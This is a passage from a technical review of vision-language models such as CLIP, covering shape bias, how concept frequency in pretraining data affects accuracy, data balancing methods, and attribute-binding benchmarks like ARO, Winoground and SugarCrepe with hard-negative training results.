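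A ViT-B/16 trained on labels recognised both objects in 23.6% of the pairs. A SigLIP ViT-B/16 with similar ImageNet accuracy recognised both in 77.8%, the same score as the far larger EVA-CLIP G/14, so a high score doesn't require a very large model. It doesn't require captions either, since DINOv2, which was trained without them, reached 61.1% with a ViT-B/14. These scores are all multiples of 1/72, which implies only 72 pairs and a standard error of about 5 points. When Doshi and colleagues limited each patch in DINOv2's middle layers to exchanging information with nearby patches, the score fell sharply.

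Training on restyled pictures, training against adversarial changes, and switching off all but the most active units all raise shape bias, but they made little or no difference to this score. They make a model less sensitive to texture without teaching it how an object's parts fit together.

### Whether a higher shape bias means less spurious structure

A rising shape bias shows that a model relies less on a spurious cue only if texture is irrelevant to the task and the model remains accurate. An elephant's skin is part of the animal, unlike the snow behind a polar bear. A cue-conflict image, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture, has no true answer, and counting "cat" as better than "elephant" is a convention based on what people say. In satellite images, texture can be the best evidence for a field or a residential area, and Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing it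 away sharply reduced accuracy on these images.

Shape bias is also a poor guide to how much a model relies on backgrounds. Across the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested, its correlation with a measure of relying on the object rather than the background was only 0.32 (10% of the variation), compared with 0.76 (58%) for the anagram score. The anagram score therefore predicts this spurious dependency better, but a correlation across such different models doesn't show that recognising whole shapes reduces it.

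A higher shape bias does not guarantee more human-like errors or greater robustness. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet on altered images, which raised its shape bias but made its errors less like people's. In the benchmark of Geirhos and colleagues, stronger adversarial training consistently raised shape bias but also made the networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions. Rotating images by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

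## Concept frequency in the pretraining data

CLIP models can average up to 80% accuracy on ImageNet and still score below 10% on more than ten of its classes, such as the night snake. A likely reason is that their training data contain few night snakes. Rarity might also strengthen spurious dependencies, because a snake that appears in only a few training images appears in few surroundings, and the model may learn those surroundings along with the snake. There is good evidence that models are less accurate on rare concepts, and there is evidence that CLIP recognises an object less reliably beside objects it rarely appears with. But the studies below don't measure whether rare concepts depend on context more than common ones do.

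### Counting concepts

Concept frequency is the number of training pairs in which a concept appears. Web datasets have no class labels, so someone has to estimate it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted them in five datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs:

1. They reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and indexed which captions contain each word. For a name like "night snake", they took the captions that contain both words.
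2. They ran RAM++, an image-tagging model, to find the pictures that show each concept.
3. They counted a pair only if it appeared in both lists.

The last step matters because captions often don't match their pictures. In 36% of YFCC-15M pairs and 5% of LAION-400M pairs, the caption and the picture had no concept in common. Splitting up names can still cause errors. For example, a caption about a snake on a road at night counts as a mention of a night snake, and only the image tagger can filter it out.

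Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Mostly the same concepts were rare in each dataset, with correlations between datasets of 0.63 to 0.97. Merging several web datasets is therefore unlikely to supply many of the missing examples.

### The log-linear law

Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For CLIP, accuracy $A$ rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of concept frequency $f$:

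$$A(f)\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

Here $b$ is the gain in accuracy from ten times as many examples. For illustration, suppose $b$ is 8 points and a concept with 1,000 examples has an accuracy of 30%. Accuracy would reach 38% with 10,000 examples, 46% with 100,000 and 54% with a million. The first 8-point gain requires 9,000 extra examples, and the last requires 900,000.

The law also makes a prediction about data scale. If a concept makes up a share $p$ of a dataset with $N$ pairs, then $f=pN$, and the accuracy gap between two concepts is

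$$A_1-A_2\approx b\log_{10}\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

If the mixture stays the same, increasing the dataset size does not change the gap between rare and common concepts. In the example, doubling the dataset would add 2.4 points to every concept.

Models might do better on common concepts for reasons other than frequency, such as having more near copies of the test images in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues removed from LAION-200M the 50 million images most similar to the test sets and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images and captions with a different distribution of concepts.

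Neither control changes the number of examples of one concept while holding everything else fixed. The law compares different concepts, and common ones may be easier to recognise for other reasons. It is therefore a good predictor of where a model will fail, but weaker evidence of how much the model would improve on a given concept if it had more examples.

### Tests made of rare concepts

To test models directly on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built Let It Wag!, a set of 130,000 web images of 290 concepts that were among the least frequent in the training sets. The concepts include eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points.

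Stronger models had a smaller gap in accuracy between ImageNet and Let It Wag! than weaker ones. Among the high-capacity models, accuracy on Let It Wag! rose by about 1.58 points for each extra point on ImageNet. These models differ in both training data and size, so the slope doesn't show the effect of either one alone. Some of the remaining gap may also reflect the choice of concepts, since a tropical kingbird is hard to tell from similar birds however many pictures a model has seen.

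*Concept-pedia* (2025) introduces Concept-10k, a broader test that covers thousands of concepts. Models that score very well on ImageNet do poorly on it, so ImageNet scores overstate the range of concepts these models can recognise.

### What a larger dataset does for rare concepts

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, report results that allow a check on the prediction about data scale. They counted concepts using captions alone, but handled names more carefully. A language model listed synonyms for each concept, and a second one discarded captions that used the word in another sense, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". They then compared the rarest fifth of the classes in each test set with the rest, using ViT-B/32 models:

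| Classes | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, common | 64.8% | 68.0% | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, rarest fifth | 55.2% | 61.0% | 5.8 |
| Nine test sets, common | 65.7% | 68.6% | 2.9 |
| Nine test sets, rarest fifth | 52.5% | 58.4% | 5.9 |

Rare classes gained about twice as much as common ones, and the gap on ImageNet shrank from 9.6 to 7.0 points, so the constant-slope law is too pessimistic here. This may be because common classes have less left to gain, since some of their errors come from ambiguous labels and can't be fixed with more data. The LAION-2B model may also have trained for longer, which could help rare classes more.

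Adding data therefore helps more with rare concepts than it did with the unusual backgrounds in CounterAnimal, but almost six times as much data closed only about a quarter of the gap on ImageNet.

### Rare names for familiar things

Sometimes a concept is common in the pretraining data but its class name is rare. ImageNet has a class called "cash machine", but LAION captions use "ATM" ten times as often. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym, after removing synonyms that could be confused with another class. This raised average accuracy on eight test sets from 62.6% to 66.0% without changing the model. The gain was 8.6 points on the flower test set but only 0.7 on ImageNet.

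Across nine test sets, the change added 4.4 points for the rarest classes and 2.1 for the others. Part of the apparent weakness on rare concepts therefore comes from difficulty matching a picture to an unfamiliar word. Image generators have the same problem. When asked for a "thorn apple", which is a flower, DALL-E 3 added thorns to the flower and SD-XL drew an apple with thorns. Both drew the flower correctly when the prompt used "datura" instead.

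Parashar and colleagues also retrieved up to 500 LAION images per class and trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder's vectors. Combined with the improved prompts, the classifier raised accuracy on common classes from 65.7% to 72.5%, but on rare classes only from 52.5% to 56.0%, slightly less than the prompts achieved on their own. Balancing the last stage of training therefore did not remove the accuracy gap between common and rare classes. The encoder may represent rare classes less well, or the images retrieved for them may be worse.

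### Why imbalance hurts CLIP less than a classifier

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* finds that CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet class correlates less with the class's frequency than the accuracy of ordinary supervised models does, and that CLIP doesn't noticeably favour common classes in its predictions. The correlation also weakens as the training set grows.

Much of the difference comes from which wrong answers the model is trained against. A supervised classifier scores every class for every picture. If a class has 10 pictures out of a million, training raises its score on those 10 and lowers it on the other 999,990. CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in the current batch, so a rare class can be a wrong answer only when the batch contains one of its own pairs.

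The study tested this by giving a supervised classifier a random subset of the classes at each training step. This made the classifier about as insensitive to frequency as a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. Sampling around 100 of the 1,000 classes worked best. Descriptive captions, more data and more varied images within each class all made CLIP less sensitive to frequency. CLIP also benefited from image-caption pairs about concepts outside the test, which a classifier can't use without labels.

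Web data helped in some ways, but with the number of images held fixed, LAION's extreme class imbalance made models more biased towards common classes. When the researchers cut the rare classes in ImageNet-Captions to one image each, or none, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on them. Using a frozen text encoder from a pretrained CLIP model largely solved this, because the encoder had learned about those classes from other data.

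These findings seem to conflict with the log-linear law, but the two studies summarise the data differently. Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over groups of concepts with similar frequencies before drawing their lines. Such averages can lie close to a line even when individual concepts are scattered far from it, so frequency can predict a group's average accuracy well but be a poor guide to the accuracy of any one concept.

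### New combinations of known objects

If CLIP relied on context instead of the objects themselves, it should fail when familiar objects appear together for the first time. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. For each model, they selected examples whose objects all appeared in its training data, but never all together.

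When searching for an image from its caption, CLIP did about as well on these examples as on known combinations. It did slightly worse when searching for a caption from an image. In both cases, performance rose with the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

$$f_{\text{avg}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

For two objects with 100,000 and 1,000 examples, the geometric mean is 10,000. Raising it to about 32,000 takes 9,000 more examples of the rare object or 900,000 more of the common one. Adding examples of the rarest object is therefore the improvement that takes the fewest new examples.

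Wiedemer and colleagues' test only partly supports their conclusion that CLIP learns objects independently of one another. They counted a combination as new if its full set of objects had never appeared together, so a scene with a man, a dog, a kite and a bench could qualify even if the training data contained thousands of images of men with dogs. Their main results also count a search as successful if the right answer is among the top ten, which may not require recognising every object. The study does not test whether CLIP learns which attribute belongs to which object, which is a harder problem.

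### Familiar objects with unusual companions

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a much stronger effect of context. They measured how often two words share a caption with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which corrects for how common each word is:

$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

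Suppose two words each appear in one caption per thousand. They would appear together by chance in one caption per million. If they actually appear together in one per ten thousand, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is about 4.6, using natural logarithms.

The researchers chose 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet object and another concept, and had an image generator draw each pair. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M then had to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. (Each pair has only one picture, so this must be a correlation between group averages.)

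The generator may draw unusual combinations less well, which would exaggerate the effect. A second test reduces this problem by using real ImageNet photographs with a small picture of another object pasted on, at most a tenth of the image's size. The accuracy gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. Differences between classes can't easily explain this result, because the pasted objects for each class had a range of PMI values.

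Scale barely reduced the gap. Among four models trained on LAION-400M, the gap on generated pictures fell from 14.8 points for ViT-B/32 to 13.4 for the much larger EVA01-g/14, which also has smaller patches. Fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap on similar photographs from 10 points to 1, but barely changed it on the generated pictures. The model had apparently learned to ignore pasted objects but was still as sensitive to context in general.

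The generative model LLaVA-1.5 showed the same dependency. With an encoder trained on LAION-400M, its accuracy on open-ended questions was 15 points higher when the concepts in the question and answer often occur together. On yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was "yes", it also answered "yes" more often when the concepts in the question often occur together. Replacing the ViT-B/32 encoder with EVA01-g/14 narrowed the gaps on three sets of questions by only 0.7 to 1.8 points.

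Both studies' results can hold because their tasks differ. In a search, the caption usually mentions the second object too, so recognising it helps. In classification, only one object counts as correct, and the other can bias the answer towards things that usually appear with it. CLIP may recognise both objects in a new combination, but one may still affect its answer about the other.

### Whether rare concepts depend more on context

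The fewer examples of a concept the pretraining data contains, the more likely it is that all of them share a spurious feature. Suppose 95% of an animal's pictures on the web show it on snow. In a sample of 10 pictures, there is a 60% chance that all of them show snow, in which case the model has no example that separates the animal from its background. In a sample of 100, the chance is 0.6%. The theorem of Wang and colleagues implies that more data of the same kind won't weaken a correlation that exists across the web, but for a rare concept, more data can supply the first exceptions.

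The evidence on this point is indirect. A model could have low accuracy on rare concepts because it relies on context or because it has learned only roughly what the objects look like. The finding that varied pictures within a class reduce sensitivity to frequency is consistent with the first explanation but doesn't test it. Qu and Xie show that context changes CLIP's answers, but they correct for the frequency of each concept, so their result doesn't show whether the effect is larger for rare ones.

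Researchers could test the link directly by comparing the accuracy drop for each animal in CounterAnimal with the number of LAION pairs that show it. A larger drop for animals that are rarer in LAION, after accounting for how hard they are to recognise in general, would support the link.

### Balancing the training data

MetaCLIP limits how much common concepts dominate. It matches captions against a list of about 500,000 words and phrases and assigns each entry a threshold $t$. If entry $c$ has $n_c$ matches, the probability of keeping a pair is

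$$P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_{c}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_c}\right)\right)$$

where the product covers every entry in the caption. With $t=20{,}000$, a caption that matches only "dog", with 2 million matches, has a 1% chance of staying. If it also mentions a rare landmark, it always stays. Common concepts can therefore exceed the threshold by appearing beside rare ones.

*Demystifying CLIP Data* (2024), the original MetaCLIP paper, compares datasets of 400 million pairs, using the same amount of training for each. Matching captions to the list raised ImageNet accuracy considerably, and balancing was equally important. But balancing can't add missing images, and Parashar and colleagues found in MetaCLIP's statistics that entries average only about 1,200 pairs, with fewer than 50 for over half of them.

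Its successor, MetaCLIP 2, looks for more pictures by including captions in other languages. Meta (2025) describes how it sets a separate threshold for each of 329 languages, so that rare entries make up the same 6% of matches in each. The table shows results for ViT-H/14, with accuracy on GLDv2, a test of landmark recognition:

| Training data | Pairs seen | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
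| English | 13 billion | 52.8% | 80.4% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 65.8% | 79.5% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 69.0% | 81.3% |

Worldwide data added 13 points on landmarks without extra training, while more than doubling the training added only 3. This is strong evidence that diversity helps with concepts that rarely appear in English captions. But wider coverage seems to need a larger model, because with the smaller ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8% even with the longer training.

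Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, balance each training batch instead of the whole dataset. They tagged 128 million pairs with 12,253 concepts. At each step, their method draws 20,480 pairs and keeps 4,096, choosing them one at a time by the score

$$h(i)=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c\in C_i}\left(\frac{t_c-n_c}{t_c}+\frac{1}{F_c}\right)$$

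Here $C_i$ is the set of concepts in pair $i$, $t_c$ is the target count for concept $c$, $n_c$ is its count in the batch so far, and $F_c$ is its count among all the pairs drawn. A concept that has reached its target adds nothing. In one example, the resulting batch contained 3,234 different concepts, compared with 1,945 in a random batch.

They trained ViT-B/32 models on 128 million samples each, including repeats:

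| Selection of pairs | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 17.3% | 5.1% |
| MetaCLIP-style balancing | 18.2% | 5.3% |
| Concept-aware batches | 21.9% | 7.5% |
| CLIP-score filter, random batches | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| CLIP-score filter, concept-aware batches | 30.1% | 12.7% |

Concept-aware batches outperformed MetaCLIP's approach, though the researchers had to rebuild that approach for a far smaller pool than it was designed for. Filtering by CLIP score helped rare concepts even more than balancing did, and the two worked well together. However, the same kind of filtering made models much more vulnerable to misleading words in the sticky-note test. In a run ten times longer, concept-aware batches kept their advantage, but it shrank slightly once the model had seen the same pairs many times.

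These studies measure accuracy, so they don't show whether balancing makes models less dependent on context. MetaCLIP's rule might reduce this dependence for common concepts, because it is more likely to keep pictures that show them beside rare things. For a rare concept, it keeps every matching pair, which raises the concept's share of the dataset but doesn't change the surroundings it appears in.

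## Word order and attribute binding

"A red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball" contain the same words but describe different scenes. Telling them apart requires binding, which means representing which attribute or role belongs to which object. CLIP models recognise cubes, balls and colours well, but often choose between two such captions little better than chance. They rely on which words a caption contains. In web data, those words are nearly always enough to identify the right caption, but they don't determine whether a caption is true. Larger models and larger datasets have done little to weaken this spurious dependency.

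### Why the set of words is usually enough

Take a batch of three images with the captions "a red cube and a blue ball", "a dog on a sofa" and "a horse eating grass". A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, can match them all, because no two captions name the same things. Suppose it gives each image's own caption a score of 10 and the others 0, where a score is the cosine similarity times 100. Its loss for choosing the first image's caption is

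$$\ln(1+2e^{-10})\approx 0.0001$$

so word order has almost nothing left to add. Now add the caption "a blue cube and a red ball". This is a hard negative, a false caption that differs only slightly from the true one. The bag-of-words model gives it a score of 10 as well, and the loss rises to

$$\ln(2+2e^{-10})\approx 0.69$$

which is the loss of a coin flip. Putting the true caption 3 points ahead, a difference of only 0.03 in cosine similarity, would cut the loss to about 0.05, but a model needs binding to do that.

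Random batches rarely contain such pairs. If one image in a thousand appeared in a batch with a swapped version of its caption, learning to tell the two captions apart would lower the average loss, which starts at about 10.4, by less than 0.001. More data of the same kind wouldn't make these pairs more common, because their frequency depends on the mixture of captions and the batch size.

### ARO and shuffled captions

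Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) proposed this explanation in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* and tested whether models can find the right caption without word order. With intact COCO captions, CLIP's ViT-B/32 ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of 5,000 images. It still did so for 42.0% after the researchers shuffled only the nouns and adjectives in every caption, and for 34.1% after they shuffled all the words. BLIP went from 81.4% to 69.0% with all words shuffled.

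"Marginal" is a generous description of such losses, since CLIP lost a third of its successes. Some of that loss may come from the strangeness of garbled text. But finding one image's caption among those of 5,000 images is hard, and CLIP clearly can do it in most of these cases using the words without their order.

The ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) benchmark measures binding directly and has over 50,000 cases. Most come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with hand-labelled objects, attributes and relations.

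| Test | Example of the choice | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse" | 50% | 63% |
| Attribution | "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% | 62% |
| COCO Order | A caption or four reorderings of it | 20% | 46% |
| Flickr30k Order | A caption or four reorderings of it | 20% | 59% |

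*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) argues that if batches explain the problem, attributes should be easier than relations, because a batch is more likely to contain the same object in two colours than the same two objects in two relations. In the paper's tests, CLIP rejected captions with one wrong attribute 68.1% of the time and those with one wrong relation 57.6% of the time.

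### Winoground

*Winoground* (2022) is smaller but harder to pass by accident. Each of its 400 sets has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird". With $s(C,I)$ for the similarity between a caption and an image, a model earns the text score for a set if it picks the right caption for both images:

$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)$$

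A model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both images, the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both. Random similarities would give 25% on the text score, 25% on the image score and about 17% on the group score. A model that ignores the images can't earn the text score, because it ranks the same caption higher for both images.

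Kamath, Hessel and Chang tested four CLIP models in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023). The models averaged 30.8% on the text score and 10.3% on the image score. The image score is below chance, as a bag-of-words model's would be. Such a model gives the two captions nearly the same vector, so both tend to match the same image.

The examples are also difficult for reasons other than binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. The four CLIP models reached a text score of 47.2% on captions of five words or fewer, compared with 18.5% on captions of more than ten words. People also struggle with some examples, and their group score on a small subset about pragmatics was only 41%.

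### Passing a test without the image

A caption like "the grass is eating the horse" is so implausible that it can be rejected without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, on the captions from ARO and similar tests. On nine of ten tasks, one of these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

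Their replacement, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 cases based on COCO. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible false captions, and people removed those that still fitted the image. The researchers then calculated how much higher each of the two text-only models scored the true caption than the false one. They balanced the cases so that the models favoured the false caption as often as the true one, and by the same amounts. Neither model could then beat chance.

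Other text-only models could still identify the correct caption. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model on DataComp-1B, fine-tuned it on COCO, and had it choose the likelier caption without seeing the image.

| Change in the false caption | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Captioning model without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Object added | 77.2% | 97.8% |
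| Attribute added | 68.2% | 99.3% |
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 81.6% |
| Objects swapped | 61.4% | 74.4% |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0% | 78.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 82.4% |

Captions with something added are longer, so a model can identify them by their length. The text-only model also scores higher than CLIP on the swapped captions, which test binding most directly. SugarCrepe's balancing removed only the cues that its two filters could detect. A model closely related to the grammar filter averaged 68.5% on the finished test, while the filter itself scored 52.7%, near chance. The critics recommend drawing true and false captions from the same source, using several of each, and scoring groups of images and captions together, as Winoground does.

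These shortcuts make high scores hard to interpret. A model that improves on ARO or SugarCrepe may have learned binding, or it may have learned to recognize false captions by their wording. The shortcuts don't explain CLIP's low scores, since CLIP did badly even with these easy cues available.

### Model size and data size

In *CREPE*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP models trained on Conceptual 12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M. They searched each dataset's captions to find which combinations of concepts a model had seen. When the false captions differed from the true one by a single concept, models trained on LAION-400M did better overall, but they scored over 10 points lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones, and 12.5 points lower in the worst case. Models trained on the two smaller datasets lost 3 to 5 points, though perhaps only because they had less accuracy to lose.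 Wiedemer and colleagues found little such loss in ordinary retrieval tests, but the wrong captions in those tests usually describe quite different scenes.

A second part of CREPE uses descriptions with 4 to 12 concepts. All the models got worse as descriptions grew longer, and they fell below chance when the false captions were made by swapping words. Neither the size of the dataset nor the size of the model made a clear difference. However, reviewers accepted only about 70% of the swapped captions as valid false captions, and this noise could hide a modest benefit of scale.

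Kamath and colleagues (2024) give more precise figures for model size. They ran more models on ARO's attribution test, which has 28,748 cases, so chance variation is only about 0.3 points.

| Image encoder | OpenAI's data | LAION | DataComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.5% | – | 58.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.1% | – | 56.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 61.1% | – | 60.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 62.9% | – |
| ViT-g/14 | – | 63.5% | – |
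| ViT-G/14 | – | 61.9% | – |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model has nearly three times as many parameters as its ViT-B/32 (428 million against 151 million) but is only 0.6 points more accurate. Among the LAION models, the largest scores lowest. Curation didn't help either, since the DataComp models score 1 to 4 points below OpenAI's models with the same encoders. People scored 100% on a sample. XVLM, which has a different design, reached 89.3%, but it was trained on Visual Genome's own descriptions, and the researchers suspect that its training data included some of the test.

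The image classifiers of Uselis and colleagues put numbers on the difference between data volume and diversity. With three values per attribute and each value in only one training combination, the researchers increased the number of images fourfold. Accuracy on new combinations stayed 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. The design all but guarantees this, because if every cube is red, no number of red cubes can show a model which feature is the shape and which is the colour. Covering more combinations worked much better:

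| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

These images contain one object each, so a model can't give an attribute to the wrong object. The experiment tests recombination, which is only part of binding. Scenes with two objects have far more combinations. A hundred objects in ten colours make 1,000 coloured objects and about 500,000 pairs. Web captions are unlikely to cover three quarters of those pairs.

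### Where the binding is lost

CLIP could fail to match attributes to objects because its encoders discard that information or because the comparison between their vectors doesn't use it. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this with computer-drawn scenes of two coloured shapes. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the frozen vectors to name, for example, the colour of the cube. The classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image vector and 100% from the text vector, even for pairings of colour and shape absent from their training. CLIP itself chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time.

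A classifier that knew only which two colours were present could reach 50%, so the roughly 12% expected from guessing among eight colours is too low a baseline. The researchers also trained encoders to list the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects, and classifiers on these encoders' vectors still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The image result is therefore more convincing than the text result.

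A second experiment strengthens the evidence that CLIP's image vector encodes which colour belongs to which shape. The task was to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, where the sphere adds no new colour or shape to the scene. A linear classifier on the image vector succeeded over 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects, while matching the image to captions did no better than chance.

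Two vectors can both contain the binding and still fail to match on it. Suppose the first two components of each vector record which objects and colours are present. The image encoder stores the binding in the third component and the text encoder stores it in the fourth:

$$u=(1,\,1,\,0.5,\,0),\qquad v_{\text{true}}=(1,\,1,\,0,\,0.5),\qquad v_{\text{swapped}}=(1,\,1,\,0,\,-0.5)$$

Both captions have a dot product of 2 with the image. A matrix $A$ that moves the fourth text component to the third changes the products to 2.25 for the true caption and 1.75 for the false one.

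Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix on the text vectors, using swapped captions as hard negatives and leaving both encoders unchanged. Accuracy on new pairings in the drawn scenes rose from 58% to 95%. The gains were smaller on real photographs, where accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribution test and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions. Those two tests also allow text-only shortcuts, so the matrix could have learned to favour plausible captions whatever the image. The gain in the drawn scenes is better evidence of binding because both captions there are equally plausible.

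Kamath and colleagues (2023) attribute more of the problem to the text encoder. They trained a language model to reconstruct a caption from its CLIP vector alone and tested it on odd captions such as "a crab lifting a rhino", which it couldn't guess from its training data. It recovered 13.2% of them exactly from the vectors of ViT-B/32 and 28.5% from those of ViT-L/14. With an encoder trained specifically for reconstruction, the figure was 92.9%, so a single vector can hold enough information.

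The larger model scored about 21 points higher on captions without spatial relations but only 4 points higher on captions with them. When the task was matching real images to captions, the larger model was not significantly better on spatial or temporal relations.

They also checked whether failed reconstruction predicts failed matching. When the language model reconstructed at least one caption in a pair incorrectly, ViT-L/14 failed to pick the right image for both captions 96% of the time. When it reconstructed both correctly, ViT-L/14 still failed 59% of the time. Information lost in the text encoder can explain many of the failures in the first group, and poor alignment between the text and image encoders could explain many in the second. The two studies also set different standards, since a vector can contain the colour of a cube without containing enough to rebuild an unusual sentence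 word for word.

### Training with hard negatives

If matching images to captions in random batches rarely requires binding, adding hard negatives to the batches should help CLIP learn it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on COCO, adding a version of each caption with swapped words and a similar-looking image for each original image. The resulting model, NegCLIP, rose from 63% to 81% on ARO's relation test, from 62% to 71% on attribution and from 46% to 86% on COCO Order, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

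Results for individual relations make the 81% less impressive:

| Relation | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47% | 99% |
| on | 52% | 86% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% |
| to the right of | 49% | 50% |
| under | 64% | 43% |
| behind | 56% | 29% |

NegCLIP improved greatly on captions that are false whatever the picture shows, such as "the shirt is wearing the man", but not at all on those that can be checked only against the picture, such as which of two people is on the left. This suggests that it learned a good deal about plausible text. The 81% score also weights all 48 relations equally. Left and right make up almost two thirds of the cases, so an average over cases would be no higher than about 63%. Hsieh and colleagues likewise concluded that earlier tests had greatly overstated the benefits of hard negatives.

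Hard negatives can also have a side effect. If every altered caption in training is false, a model can lower its loss by penalising any caption that looks altered. The 2024 study by Kamath and colleagues tests this with hard positives, which are small changes that keep a caption true. Some replace a word with a synonym, such as "chestnut grass" for "brown grass". Others change only the order, such as "the open door and the crouched cat". To succeed, a model has to score both the original caption $c$ and the hard positive $c_p$ above the hard negative $c_n$:

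$$s(c,I)>s(c_n,I)\quad\text{and}\quad s(c_p,I)>s(c_n,I)$$

The table gives accuracy without and with the second condition. DAC-LLM is CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives and on captions written by a language model. The last two models are the researchers' own.

| Model | Replaced words, without and with | Swapped words, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.6%, 46.8% | 60.5%, 49.6% |
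| NegCLIP | 68.6%, 52.1% | 70.9%, 56.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6%, 48.9% | 72.0%, 61.1% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9%, 55.7% | 74.3%, 60.5% |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0%, 58.0% | 73.2%, 61.1% |
| Chance | 50%, 33.3% | 50%, 33.3% |

Some drop in scores is inevitable because the stricter test is harder to pass by chance, but DAC-LLM's advantage over CLIP on replaced words also shrinks, from 26 points to 2. DAC-LLM gave the original true captions an average similarity of 0.160. True captions with a synonym swapped in averaged 0.131, slightly below the 0.134 for false captions.

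Odd wording may account for part of this. The synonyms include "ebony socks" and "ingesting woman", and CLIP matches pictures poorly to rare names even without hard-negative training. Reordered captions avoid the problem because they use the same words as the originals. On these captions, models trained with hard negatives dropped 12.5 points on average, hardly more than CLIP's 10.9, and stayed well ahead of CLIP. So hard negatives do seem to teach some binding, along with a tendency to reject unfamiliar wording.

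Adding hard positives to training on hard negatives raised the stricter scores by only 2.3 points for replaced words and 0.6 points for swapped words. The benefit was also narrow, since a model trained only on reordered captions scored 51.6% on the stricter test with synonyms, while the model trained on both kinds of change scored 58.0%.

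## What a larger language model changes

In a generative vision-language model, a small network called the projector converts the image encoder's patch tokens into inputs for a language model. The language model then uses these inputs and the question to write an answer.

The language model may correct for the encoder's spurious cues, for example by relying on the patches that show a bear and ignoring the snow. But it can also introduce spurious dependencies of its own. Having learned that dogs have four legs, it may answer "four" when the picture clearly shows a dog with five. This dependency is spurious because the number of legs dogs usually have doesn't determine how many this one has.

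Bayes' rule shows how expectation and evidence should combine. For a picture $x$ of a dog,

$$\log\frac{P(5\mid x)}{P(4\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid 5)}{P(x\mid 4)}+\log\frac{P(5)}{P(4)}$$

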